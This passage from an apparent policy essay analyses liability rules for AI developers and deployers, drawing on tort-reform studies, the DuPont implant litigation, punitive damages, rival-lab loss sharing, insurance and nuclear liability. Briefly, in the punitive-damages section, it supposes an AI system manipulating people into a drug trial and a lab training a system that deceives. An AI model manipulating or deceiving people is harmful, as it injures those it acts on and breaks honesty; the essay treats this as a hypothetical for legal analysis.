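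Joint and several liability can also raise the amount firms expect to pay when the outcome in court is uncertain. Suppose a victim with a claim of 100 has a 50% chance of winning against each of two equally responsible, solvent firms, and the two outcomes are independent. Under several liability, she expects to collect 50. Under joint and several liability, she collects the full 100 if she wins against either firm, so she expects 75, and each firm's expected payment rises from 25 to 37.5. This increase could partly offset the difficulty of proving what went wrong inside a language model. When the outcomes are independent, joint and several liability also discourages settlement, which makes trials more likely.

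### How a liable developer deals with its deployers

Shavell lists extending liability to a firm's business partners as one remedy for the judgment-proof problem. This reduces risk to the extent that those partners have assets at stake and can control what the firm does. *The Relevance of Law and Economics for Fire Safety*, a 2026 paper on construction, similarly argues that joint and several liability suits a main contractor that oversees its subcontractors, while proportionate shares may suit firms that cannot control one another.

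A developer has some control over its customers, including whether to accept them. In the worked example, the developer bears a cost of 6.4 if the deployer can pay its half. If the deployer is worth only 20, that cost rises by 2.6 to 9.0 under several liability, and by 6.3 to 12.7 under joint and several liability. Joint and several liability therefore gives the developer more than twice as much reason to screen customers for their ability to pay.

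Screening by wealth can exclude owners who could easily pay for the risk they create. Shavell imagines requiring $2 million in assets to own a chemical plant that could cause losses of several million dollars but whose expected losses are only about $100,000. The deployer worth 20 is in the same position as the excluded owners, because its half of the expected harm would be only 3.7 if it took as much care as a solvent firm.

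A lab could instead require customers to carry insurance. If the insurer can observe the deployer's care and sets the premium accordingly, the deployer behaves as if it could pay its half, and the total cost falls to 12.7. If the insurer cannot observe care, a fully insured deployer spends nothing on safety, and the total rises to 20.2. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that insurance requirements can improve or weaken care for the same reason. An insurer could easily verify that a health company employs a pharmacist, but not how carefully the pharmacist reads the chatbot's answers.

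Charging risky customers more can make them less careful. This finding comes from theories of lending, because a 1980 American pollution law raised the question of whether banks should pay to clean up after the firms they finance. Courts held some banks liable and exempted others, according to *Environmental Risks and Bank Liability*. *How Liable Should a Lender Be?* (Pitchford 1995) showed that making lenders liable for a judgment-proof firm can increase the number of accidents, because the lender charges more interest and the borrower, left with less to lose, takes less care.

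The same thing can happen with the fee a deployer pays for a model. Suppose a developer spends 4 on safety regardless of its liability. A deployer worth 20 pays its fee at the end of the year, unless an accident has bankrupted it. Making the developer cover the 30 in damages that the deployer cannot pay raises the fee by about 3.7. Because a bankrupt deployer avoids this increase, an accident now costs it only 16.3. It therefore cuts its safety spending from 1 to 0.8, and the chance of harm rises from 10% to 11.1%.

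A lab can avoid this result more easily than a bank because it can respond to liability by improving its own product. Customers also usually pay for a model as they use it, so an accident does not cancel most of the fee. In Pitchford's model, partial lender liability works best, as does an equivalent rule requiring owners to put in some of their own money. Replying to comments on *How Liable Should a Lender Be?*, Pitchford (2001) wrote that the perverse effect is weaker when creditors have more bargaining power. Large labs have more bargaining power when they deal with small customers.

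Monitoring works better than a flat surcharge because it lets the fee or the contract depend on what the deployer does. If the two firms in the worked example could agree on safety spending and check it, joint and several liability would lead them to the best outcome, a total cost of 11.9, because together they pay for all the harm. The agreement would save them 3.2 a year, compared with 1.6 under several liability, where part of the benefit goes to victims whom the deployer cannot compensate. Joint and several liability therefore gives a lab about twice as much reason to pay for monitoring.

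A lab that serves its model over the internet can monitor traffic and cut off customers, but it cannot see whether a human checks the model's answers. A lab that has released its weights can neither monitor traffic nor cut off customers. If monitoring costs more than it saves, a liable lab can instead refuse risky customers, which would harm small health companies most, or replace the deployer and run the product itself.

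If the lab takes over the role, one firm controls both kinds of safety work and pays for all the harm, so the total cost is again 11.9. But under several liability, a lab may prefer to leave the risky part of the business to a separate company with few assets. If the two can agree on safety spending, they together bear only 10.4, and victims bear some of the harm. If they cannot agree, the company with few assets takes so little care that the two bear 12.0, slightly more than a single firm would. *Liability and organizational choice* describes the same trade-off, in which contracting out to nearly insolvent firms avoids some liability, but their lack of care can create enough additional liability that contracting out is not worthwhile.

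Theories of extended liability differ on how much liability the richer firm should bear, mainly because they describe different relationships between the firms. Pommey finds that a regulator should put all penalties on a principal, the firm that directs the work, if its agent might be unable to pay. Nearly equal penalties are best when two agents both control the risk. A lab that dictates how a customer tests its chatbot looks like a principal, but a lab with thousands of customers on standard terms is closer to one of two agents.

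Regulation can also make extended liability unnecessary. *The Benefits of Extended Liability* (Hiriart and Martimort, 2006) studies a firm whose care nobody else can observe and a richer partner bound to it by contract. Making more of the partner's wealth available after an accident can improve the result, but adds nothing if the regulator also controls their contract. No regulator sets the fees between labs and health companies, so the paper gives some support to making labs liable for what their customers cannot pay.

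### What happened when American states cut back the rule

Most American states have restricted joint and several liability, many of them between 1985 and 1992. The typical reform made a defendant liable for the whole award only if it bore at least a certain share of the blame, commonly 50%. Carvell and colleagues found that these reforms reduced accidents, although they should have increased them if liability for a poor partner's share makes rich firms more careful.

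The study used nationwide death certificates from 1981 to 2004. It excluded car accidents, which many other laws affect, and drug overdoses, which rarely lead to lawsuits. This left about 17 deaths per 100,000 people a year, from causes such as falls, suffocation, drowning and fires. The study then compared changes in death rates between states that had adopted a reform and states that had not, adjusting for income, age, unemployment, alcohol use and each state's long-run trend.

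Deaths fell by 2.8% after a reform, with a margin of error of about 1.9 percentage points. Accounting for other changes to injury law raised the estimate to 3.4%. These estimates imply roughly 1,400 to 1,700 fewer deaths a year if every state had adopted the reform.

Several checks support the result. Death rates did not change significantly in the two years before a reform, so an existing trend probably doesn't explain the fall. The reforms had no detectable effect on car accidents or overdoses. Deaths outside hospitals fell by 4.4%, which suggests that accidents became rarer, and not just that doctors treated victims better. Reforms that had been in place for more than five years had a larger effect, 4.6%, which would make sense if people needed time to learn about the law.

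An earlier study by Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd found no significant effect of the same reforms. Carvell and colleagues say their result differs mainly because they allowed for state trends and treated overdoses, which were rising quickly, separately. Both choices are sensible, but the result would be more secure if it also appeared without them. Studies of medicine have found similar effects. The review *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics* describes a study by Iizuka in which restricting joint and several liability reduced preventable complications. Janet Currie and Bentley MacLeod had earlier found fewer Caesarean sections and fewer complications of labour after such reforms. The hospital is usually the rich defendant in those cases, so the reforms left doctors with more of the liability.

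In Carvell and colleagues' explanation, a victim under joint and several liability can collect everything from the richest defendant, so has little reason to pursue anyone else. After a reform, the rich defendant can reduce what it owes by proving that others were also to blame. It may demand evidence from them or bring them into court, which takes their time and money even if they could never pay damages. The 2012 version of *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability* emphasises that reform can therefore make judgment-proof parties more careful, contrary to earlier theory.

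The worked example can reproduce this result. Suppose that under joint and several liability victims sue only the developer, which never uses its recourse against the deployer. The developer spends 9 on safety, the deployer spends nothing, and the chance of harm is 10%. After a switch to several liability, the developer brings the deployer into court. The deployer can then lose its assets of 20, and its owners bear another 10 in legal costs and lost time, so it acts as if it had 30 at stake. The deployer spends 1.62 and the developer spends 3.37. The chance of harm falls to 8.7%, even though the two firms' combined spending on safety falls from 9 to about 5.

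The study's theory does not predict that every such reform will save lives. Suppose courts judge each firm's fault imperfectly, and one firm's fault alone causes harm of 40 while fault by both causes 100. When both are at fault, each should pay the 60 that its fault added, so an equal split of 50 each is too little. If one firm's fault alone instead causes 60, each should pay 40, and an equal split is too much. Joint and several liability can do worse in both cases if the rich firm pays 100 and the poor one nothing. Carvell and colleagues also say that if large organisations can take precautions most efficiently, reform should lead to more accidents.

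That last condition is the main obstacle to applying their findings to AI. The drop in deaths was concentrated among children under six and people over 64, and Carvell and colleagues suggest that landlords and others like them took more care to prevent falls. A landlord can fix a staircase without help from a richer firm, but a health company that uses a lab's model over the internet cannot retrain it, though it can test answers and hire a pharmacist. For harms that the company could catch, the American evidence is a good reason to keep it exposed to lawsuits. For harms that only the lab can prevent, freeing the lab from its customers' unpaid shares of damages would probably reduce the safety work that matters most.

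A legislature could keep the developer liable for the whole award and still give the deployer a financial stake in preventing harm. It could require the court to decide the deployer's share in the same case, even if the victim sued only the developer. The developer could then recover money from the deployer without a second lawsuit. In the worked example with a deployer worth 20, ensuring that the developer collects that 20 lowers the total cost from 19 to 15.1.

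## What happened when component suppliers were sued

In the early 1990s, patients injured by a medical product sued the American chemical companies that had supplied its material, after the small firm that made the product went bankrupt. An AI lab would be in a similar position if it were liable for accidents caused by a deployer that could not pay damages. The suppliers' response is therefore the nearest historical evidence of what a lab might do.

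### Five cents' worth of plastic

Vitek was the leading American maker of artificial jaw joints. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved its implant in 1983, and surgeons across the country adopted it. Several years later they noticed that the implants were breaking up and that patients were losing bone. In January 1990 the FDA told Vitek to warn surgeons against implanting any more, and Vitek filed for bankruptcy that June.

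The patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a plastic for the implants. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, count 651 lawsuits in more than 40 states. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, and the company had earned a few thousand dollars from it in total. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation lasted ten years and cost it over $40 million.

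American law already protected suppliers whose material was not itself defective. DuPont had relied on this since the 1950s, telling implant makers that its plastics were not made for medical use and that the makers must trust their own medical judgment. The law helped DuPont win its trials, but the company still had to pay to fight them.

Recipients of silicone breast implants were also suing suppliers, and suppliers began to leave the market. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning stopped selling to makers of permanent implants in 1992. In January 1993 DuPont wrote to its customers about the "unpredictable and excessive costs" of this business and gave makers of permanent implants about a year to find other materials. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Many of the rest demanded indemnities and proof that the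 buyer had enough insurance or assets to honour them.

### Why the suppliers left instead of charging more

A liable supplier can normally raise its price, as the developer does in the worked example. Galasso and Luo use a simple model to show when that fails. Let the most that any implant maker would pay for a unit of material be 1, and let *l* be the supplier's expected loss from lawsuits on each unit it sells. If the material costs nothing to produce, the most profitable price is

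(1 + *l*)/2

With no lawsuits, the price is 0.5 and half the implant makers buy. If the expected loss *l* is 0.5, the price rises to 0.75 and only a quarter buy. Once *l* reaches 1, no price customers would accept covers the loss, so the supplier leaves the market. If its other markets are 99 times as large, leaving reduces its profit by 1%. It therefore has almost as much reason as before to develop new plastics, but the implant makers have no material to build with.

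If DuPont earned $3,000 from Vitek's implants at five cents each, it supplied material for 60,000 of them. Its legal costs then came to about $670 per implant. A patient might well have paid that much more for a sound jaw joint. But DuPont couldn't have predicted the figure, and suppliers found it hard to charge implant makers more than other buyers, because implant makers could buy the same plastic from wholesalers.

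### What happened to implant research

To measure the damage, Galasso and Luo collected 46,645 American medical device patents with application dates from 1985 to 1995. The patent office sorts these patents into about 2,700 narrow categories. Galasso and Luo searched the patent texts for implant terms and counted a category as implants if at least 80% of its patents concerned them. They left out jaw and breast implants because the failed products themselves could have discouraged inventors in those fields. They compared the change in patenting after 1990 in implant categories with the change in all other device categories.

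If patenting of implants had followed the same trend as patenting of other devices, each implant category would have produced 1.54 patents a year after 1990. The actual number was about 0.56 lower, a difference of 36%.

| What Galasso and Luo counted | Compared with | Change after 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Implant patents | Other medical device patents | **36% lower** |
| FDA applications for high-risk implants | Applications for other high-risk devices | 50% lower |
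| Patents on the plastics used in implants | Similar chemical patents | No significant change |
| DuPont's own patents on those plastics | DuPont's similar chemical patents | No significant change |

After component suppliers were sued, both small and large implant makers that bought from them cut back on research. The six largest cut back least, by about 18%, perhaps because they could afford the indemnities and insurance that the remaining suppliers demanded. A health company with twenty employees would be less able to afford these if AI labs demanded them.

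Supplier withdrawals probably explain much of the fall in implant patenting, but not all of it. Implant makers' own fear of lawsuits is a less likely cause, because patenting fell more among American firms than among foreign ones, which faced the same liability when they sold in the United States but could more easily buy plastic from suppliers elsewhere. Weaker demand from patients also seems unlikely, because hospital records for 32 kinds of procedure show no significant drop in operations that used implants. Patenting began to fall in 1990, before the biggest suppliers left, but the shortfall was four times as large by 1995.

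Galasso and Luo estimate that for four common kinds of implant, the missing devices cost patients, hospitals and manufacturers between $4.1 billion and $11.9 billion a year. The estimate leaves out much of the benefit of having fewer faulty devices. Patent counts also don't measure whether the implants that remained on the market were safer, so the study is better evidence about withdrawal than about safety.

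### After Congress protected the suppliers

Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act in August 1998. The Act exempts suppliers of raw materials and bulk components for implants from liability if they take no part in designing, testing or producing the implant and what they supply is not itself dangerous or defective. A supplier can ask the court for an early dismissal of the claim against it, which would avoid most of the expense that DuPont had faced. By 2016 suppliers had invoked the Act in five cases and won them all.

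In the online appendix to the study's 2022 published version, Galasso and Luo follow American firms' patents up to 2010. The shortfall in implant patents stayed about the same until the end of the 1990s, began to shrink in 2000 and disappeared by 2002. Patenting did not then rise above its old level, which suggests that the missing inventions were lost rather than postponed. The recovery fits the timing of the Act, but implant makers had also been finding new materials and offering suppliers stronger indemnities, and the effects of these changes cannot be separated with these data.

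The Act also has a drawback: when an implant maker goes bankrupt, the Act can leave injured patients with no defendant who has money. This mattered little for the jaw implants, since DuPont was winning its trials anyway. The Act also probably reduced safety very little, because a plastics supplier that stays out of an implant's design can do little to make the implant safer. A similar exemption would do more harm if the supplier could have prevented the injuries.

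### When the pressure made products safer

Liability does not usually drive firms out of a market. *Product liability, research and development, and innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared large American manufacturers in the early 1980s, using what each paid for liability insurance. It found that, at their average level, liability costs raised research spending relative to sales by 15%. The effect was positive at low and moderate costs and negative at very high ones. Liability was more closely linked to research on products than to research on production methods, as one would expect if firms were responding to lawsuits over unsafe designs. But the study compares different firms instead of following a change in the law, so the link may exist because inventive firms pay more to insure new products.

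Holding a product's users liable can also affect its makers. *Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2017) found that medical device patenting fell after American states limited the liability of healthcare providers, with the largest declines in fields where malpractice claims were common. A likely reason is that doctors who fear lawsuits will pay for devices that prevent injuries. Similarly, a health company liable for harm caused by an AI model it uses might pay more for a safer model, if it could tell which one was safer.

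The clearest evidence that research can shift towards safety comes from radiation scanners. In October 2009 a Los Angeles hospital disclosed that it had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal dose during brain scans, because it had set up a scanner incorrectly. The FDA eventually learned of about 385 overexposed patients at six hospitals and concluded that the manufacturers, GE and Toshiba, had broken no rules. But the *New York Times* published more than 20 articles on medical radiation over two years, and patients and doctors became more aware of the danger.

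Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, compared eight categories of patents on reducing radiation risk with 132 other patent categories for the same kinds of device, from 2005 to 2015. After 2010, each safety category produced about 3.4 patents a year, 110% more than the 1.6 expected from the trend in the other categories. The numbers are small, about 27 patents a year across all eight categories instead of about 13. With other medical devices as the comparison, the increase was between 36% and 87%. Applications to sell new radiation devices also rose by about 30% relative to other devices.

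Some of the new features were simple, such as alerts about high doses. Another, a method of constructing images, can reduce the dose by up to 80–90%, according to Galasso and Luo (2023) in *Managing Medical Device Liability through Innovation*. Large established firms responded more strongly than small ones in launching new products, according to the 2021 version of Galasso and Luo's radiation study.

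No liability rule changed in 2009, so this case mainly tests the effect of fear and publicity, although lawsuits were also a threat. It is relevant to AI mainly because the manufacturers made the hospitals' mistakes harder to repeat. A lab could similarly train its model to ask about kidney disease before recommending a dose, whether or not the health company had thought to test for this.

Customers will not pay for every feature of this kind. Galasso and Luo give the example of childproof medicine containers, which protect drug companies in court but which many adults find too hard to open. A chatbot that asks several questions before answering could be just as unpopular. Liability matters most for features that customers dislike, because publicity and competition give a lab little reason to add them.

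Suing the firms that make a product has a different effect from suing their suppliers. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading device makers from 1995 to 2020. During mass litigation, which lasted about seven years on average, a firm was about 40% less likely to apply to sell a new product in the affected category. The mass litigations in the study covered 215,483 individual cases, according to a summary by the Cato Institute (2024), an American think tank. The number of new products recovered soon after the litigation ended, patenting did not slow down, and devices introduced during and after it were safer than earlier ones.

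The law itself may cause part of the delay. Galasso and Luo note that victims' lawyers can use a redesign as evidence that the original product was defective, so lawyers advise firms to be careful about changing a product while a case is open. AI labs release new models every few months, and a long delay in correcting a known fault could injure many people.

### A plastics supplier and a model developer

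Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where suppliers might withdraw as DuPont did. They expect withdrawal when a large supplier sells to many other markets, its customers are small and likely to go bankrupt, and the firms can't manage the risk through contracts and insurance. A large lab that sells to small health companies fits this description fairly well, but whether it would act as DuPont did depends on four further comparisons.

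Sales of plastics for implants were about 0.005% as large as sales to other industries, so suppliers lost almost no revenue by leaving the implant market. An AI lab may also earn little from health chatbots compared with its other business, so it might also withdraw from medicine. But a model makes up a much larger share of a chatbot's cost than five cents of plastic does of an implant's. In the worked example, making the developer pay all the damages instead of none raises its fee by only about a quarter, and the product remains profitable. And if labs were liable for every use of their models, they couldn't avoid liability by moving to other markets. Low revenue from a small field is therefore a reason to expect withdrawal only if the liability falls mostly on that field.

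The biggest difference is in the **ability to reduce the risk**, and it favours liability for developers. In Galasso and Luo's model, the supplier cannot change *l*, the expected loss on each sale, so it can only raise its price or leave the market. Suppose *l* is 1.2, which would drive the supplier out, but safety work could reduce it to 0.4. The supplier could then charge 0.7, sell to 30% of the customers and earn 0.09 before paying for the safety work. It would stay if that work cost less than 0.09. A lab can retrain its model, test it and filter its answers, so it is more like the scanner manufacturers than like DuPont. For harm that it cannot reduce, such as a leak from a deployer's own customer database, it is more like DuPont, and an exemption like the one in the 1998 Act would reduce safety only slightly.

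DuPont sold the same plastics to many industries and left medical questions to its customers. An AI lab that monitors its traffic knows more about how its product is used than DuPont did, which is a reason to hold it responsible for dangers that the traffic reveals. The developer of an open-weight model cannot see how its model is used, so on this point its claim to protection is as strong as DuPont's.

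An AI lab can withdraw from a market more easily than DuPont could. DuPont needed about a year to phase out its sales, while a lab can cut off a customer in days or train its model to decline medical questions from everyone. But a lab can also refuse customers more selectively. DuPont stopped supplying all makers of permanent implants, including careful ones, whereas a lab could keep the health companies that test their products and drop those that don't. Selective refusal would make deployers safer, so ease of refusal is an argument against developer liability only if checking each customer costs more than the customer is worth.

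If a liable lab turned a company away, the company could use an open-weight model instead. Implant makers had trouble replacing their plastics, and some of the foreign suppliers that kept selling had few assets in the United States for a court to reach. A health company could probably switch models much faster, so a lab's withdrawal might harm new products less than DuPont's did. But it could harm safety more if the replacement came from a developer that had done less safety work and that no patient could sue.

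## Harm larger than any firm can pay

A large AI lab can pay $1 million to a patient whose kidneys have failed, but no lab could pay for the harm caused by a pandemic. When harm exceeds everything a lab owns, the lab is judgment-proof too. Moving liability from a poor deployer to a rich developer therefore solves only part of the problem.

Let *A* be the most that a lab can pay, and *H* a larger harm that occurs with probability *p*. The expected harm to the public is *pH*, but the lab's expected payment is only *pA*. If the lab makes the harm less likely, it gains only the fraction *A*/*H* of what the public gains.

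How much a lab could pay is hard to estimate because much of its value consists of expected profits that a disaster could wipe out. Suppose the figure is $50 billion. For comparison, Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. In its prospectus, Anthropic also warns investors that a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover. As benchmarks for the size of the harm, Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, cites estimates of $125 billion for Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States.

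| Harm | Share of the harm the lab weighs | Public's gain if the chance falls by 1 in 10,000 | Lab's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million (kidney injury) | 100% | $100 | $100 |
| $125 billion (hurricane) | 40% | $12.5 million | $5 million |
| $16 trillion (pandemic) | 0.3% | $1.6 billion | $5 million |

The lab would turn down a $10 million precaution that was worth $1.6 billion to the public. A health company with $200,000 would gain only $20 from the same precaution, so making the lab liable still helps a great deal. But even a lab ten times as rich would take into account only about 3% of the harm from a pandemic.

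### Whether negligence does better

Strict liability also gives a lab no reason to make a disaster smaller, unless doing so would bring the harm below what the lab can pay. Negligence can do better, as it did for a deployer with few assets. This is partly why Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, prefers it for labs. Under negligence, a company lawyer could tell the lab's managers that better testing might save the firm from bankruptcy.

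His example is a lab with $5 billion in assets that might cause $200 billion in harm. The table shows what each of the lab's options would cost, in millions of dollars.

| Safety regime | Price | Chance of disaster | Total cost to the public and the lab | Lab's cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 4,000 | 100 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 2,010 | **60** |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 1,050 | 75 |
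| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | **400** | 205 |

Under strict liability the lab chooses the basic regime. Negligence improves on this, but not by much. If a court would require the advanced regime, the lab complies, because complying costs $50 million and being careless costs at least $60 million. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence also gives the lab a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive regime, but his numbers don't support this. The most the lab can expect to lose is 2% of $5 billion, or $100 million, so no threat of damages could make it spend $200 million on that regime. The lab would have to be worth about $30 billion before negligence made it do so, and $37.5 billion before strict liability did.

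Ramakrishnan also disputes Weil's view that negligence law cannot apply to the decision to build or release a dangerous model. In 2014, Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. A court could treat the release of a model the same way.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Nobody can collect damages for human extinction, or from a company that a catastrophe has bankrupted. Weil therefore proposes in *Your AI Breaks It?* that courts charge companies for these risks earlier, when a system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been far worse. In his example, an AI system struggling to recruit patients for a drug trial manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer severe side effects and sue. The court would make the responsible company compensate them under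 strict liability and pay punitive damages for the uninsurable risk it had taken.

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for each victim's share:

*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ/*C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ/*E*ₐ)

Here *N* is the expected harm for which nobody could collect damages, *C*ₚ is the victim's own loss, and *C*ₜ is the expected total of all losses that courts can compensate. The last fraction compares how closely this victim's injury is tied to the catastrophic risk (*E*ₚ) with the average for all such injuries (*E*ₐ). If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, *E*ₚ is 1. If they reduce the catastrophic risk by only 10%, *E*ₚ is 0.2.

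Suppose releasing a model created a 1 in 16,000 chance of a $16 trillion catastrophe, so *N* is $1 billion. If a patient lost $1 million out of $20 million in compensable losses, and her injury had an average connection to the catastrophic risk, she would receive $50 million in punitive damages. If the connection were a fifth of the average, she would receive $10 million. All the victims together would collect about $1 billion, which a lab with $50 billion could pay. The lab would then have a reason to weigh the whole risk instead of 0.3% of it.

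Punitive damages for near misses can cover uninsurable harm only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. Weil calculates that with 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harm up to 1,000 times the insurable maximum. If that maximum is $50 billion, they could cover $50 trillion, which is more than the harm from a pandemic. With ten near misses for every catastrophe, they could cover only $500 billion, or 3% of that harm.

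A lab might also learn to prevent the near misses without reducing the danger behind them. Weil concedes this in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* and answers that courts should give heavy weight to the connection between the injury and the larger risk. This is right in principle, but juries would have to estimate both that connection and *N*. Weil hopes safety researchers can help by testing whether a system could cause each kind of catastrophe and how likely it is to do so.

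Punitive damages could also give a lab more reason not to look for problems because, as Ramakrishnan notes, evidence that the lab knew of a danger can expose it to such damages. Weil's formula reduces this problem by basing *N* on what the lab should reasonably have known, although a court may struggle to determine what a test would have found if nobody ran it.

The proposal does not settle how a developer and a deployer should divide punitive damages. In the drug trial, the lab trained a system that would deceive people, and the drug company put it in charge of recruiting patients. If a court charged a small deployer $50 million, the deployer would go bankrupt and the lab would learn little from the case. Courts therefore need to make the lab pay damages, unless the deployer created the danger and can pay them itself.

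### Making rival labs share the loss

If a frontier lab could not pay all that it owed for a disaster, Friedman would require the other frontier labs to cover the rest, each in proportion to how risky it was. American states have similar arrangements for insurance companies that fail.

Suppose there are five labs worth $50 billion each, and one causes $200 billion in harm. It pays $50 billion, and the other four split the remaining $150 billion, paying $37.5 billion each. The lab that caused the harm loses no more than it would without the rule, so the rule does not change its incentive to prevent the disaster. But if its rivals could cut the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.1%, each would save about $340 million on average, so they would have a strong reason to demand audits or share tools for aligning models. Deployers would owe nothing under this scheme, although labs would have a reason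 to ask about each other's riskiest customers.

If others help to pay for the harm a lab causes, the lab may take more risks. Friedman's main answer is that the others should pay only after the lab has nothing left, so that it is no better protected than it is now. He adds that bankrupting a lab might be unwise if its technology would then pass to a less careful owner.

His method of setting the shares is a more serious weakness. He suggests estimating each lab's risk from its computing power, model size and AI revenue. A lab that spent more on alignment would owe the same amount, so the formula would reward labs for being small rather than careful. Each lab would also prefer to let the others pay for monitoring, and a lab racing its rivals may refuse to let them inspect its models. Even if the scheme worked perfectly, the five labs could pay only 1.6% of the cost of a pandemic.

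### Compulsory insurance

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes that developers of frontier models carry insurance against events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Developers would be strictly liable up to a cap set well above what they could pay themselves. Trout doubts that a cap much higher than $200 billion would make developers more careful, and expects it would only reduce their activity.

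Insurance could also correct for labs' optimism. The labs that advance fastest may be those that most underestimate the danger, and an insurer would base their premiums on its own estimate of the risk.

Suppose an insurer covers the whole $200 billion for the lab in Ramakrishnan's example. As with a deployer's insurance, the effect depends on whether the premium reflects how much care the insured firm takes. If the premium equals the expected harm under the safety regime the lab runs, the lab chooses the comprehensive regime. If the premium is the same whatever the lab does, the lab chooses no safety regime, and the chance of disaster is 2%, twice what it would be without insurance.

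An insurer doesn't need to price the risk exactly to give a lab a reason to adopt the comprehensive safety regime. For a lab with no safety regime, the premium would be about $4 billion. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that nuclear insurers have varied their premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports. A discount of that size would save the lab $1.6 billion, eight times what the comprehensive regime costs. The insurer's ability to verify that the lab follows the regime matters more than exact pricing.

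A larger obstacle is finding anyone to provide the cover. Trout and colleagues estimate that private insurers could absorb a loss in the low tens of billions of dollars, and that governments would have to cover anything much larger. Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) warns that a public agency would struggle to learn as much about the risk as the lab knows, so it may not be able to set a good price.

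### What insurers do about AI now

Many insurers have so far responded to AI by excluding it from coverage. Since January 2026, new standard wording has let American insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. According to Trout and colleagues, insurers including WR Berkley and Cincinnati Financial have also filed their own exclusions, and state regulators have approved more than 80% of such forms. Jergler (2026) reported in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* that the trend continued through the year. According to Lucas (2026) in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, the exclusions were also spreading through professional liability policies by November, and most customers had not checked whether they were still covered. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and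 Adoption*, proposes government measures to build a market for AI insurance.

Insurance policies that never mention AI often cover it by default. In March 2026, such policies accounted for more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents (systems that act with little human oversight). If an insurer doesn't know that a policy covers a chatbot, it can't offer a lower premium for a safe one.

A few insurers now sell policies written for AI, which cover losses such as those from hallucinations or leaked data. The highest limits are about $50 million, so covering $200 billion would take 4,000 policies of that size.

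Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers test AI systems and give discounts for good safeguards. Their proposal doesn't show that a lab's safety work already lowers its premium, and the lead author works for a company that underwrites AI risks. The closest evidence comes from cyber insurance, where firms with excellent security can get discounts of up to 25%. In a survey of German businesses, losses from cyberattacks rose by about 70% over four years among insured firms, compared with 250% across the economy. The difference is encouraging, but it may only reflect insurers accepting more careful firms.

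The new policies could also change how developers and deployers share the risk. Three developers supply over 80% of the models that businesses build on, so one fault could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. Trout and colleagues therefore suggest that deployers' policies exclude losses caused by failures of the underlying model. The health company's insurer would pay if the company had set up its chatbot badly, but not if the lab had trained the model badly. In the kidney case, both the setup and the training were faulty, and the company and its insurer could argue for years about the cause. The exclusion would give the company a reason to look for a safer model, but would also leave it uninsured against the failures it is least able to prevent.

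### How American nuclear law pays for an accident

The nuclear industry has long combined compulsory insurance with payments by rival firms. Nuclear laws around the world also generally channel liability to a plant's operator, who pays for an accident while equipment suppliers are largely exempt. American law reaches a similar result by letting the operator's cover also pay for a supplier's liability.

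The American nuclear liability system dates from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which Congress has extended to 2065. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* lists the current limits.

| Who pays for an accident | Up to |
|---|---|
| Private insurers of the site | $500 million |
| Owners of all 95 reactors, at about $158 million per reactor | $15 billion |
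| The same owners, through a 5% surcharge | $750 million |
| Taxpayers, if Congress agrees | No set limit |

The owners can spread their payments over several years, because none has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a single year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). The first three rows add up to about $16 billion, or 8% of a $200 billion disaster. The system has never had to cover an accident on that scale. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

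This is close to Friedman's proposal, except that the owner of the damaged reactor contributes no more per reactor than the owners of the other 94. That owner also loses its plant, which is a reason to be careful, but damages to the public add little to that reason. The other owners have a strong reason to watch it. Trout describes how the industry's own inspection body once got a utility's two top executives dismissed by showing the board and the federal regulator the warnings it had given and the utility had ignored.

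That episode supports Friedman's prediction that firms will police each other if they share the cost. But federal regulators also license and inspect the plants, so we cannot tell from the industry's safety record how much liability achieved by itself. Weil thinks a cap like Price-Anderson's makes sense for compensating victims but not for preventing catastrophes. He argues that regulators know how to make a reactor safe, whereas nobody can yet write rules that would make an advanced AI system safe. Kierans and colleagues think the cap could be useful as a reward, because a lab might accept certified safety practices in return for limited liability. That trade is worth making only if the certified practices reduce the risk by more than the cap raises it by weakening the lab's own incentive to prevent harm.

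### India's experiment with supplier liability

India departed from the usual nuclear rules in 2010. Its law made the operator pay victims up to 15 billion rupees (less than $200 million), whether or not it was at fault, and made the government responsible for the rest. But the operator could recover what it had paid from a supplier whose equipment or materials were defective, as Toppo (2025) explains in *The Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India Bill*.

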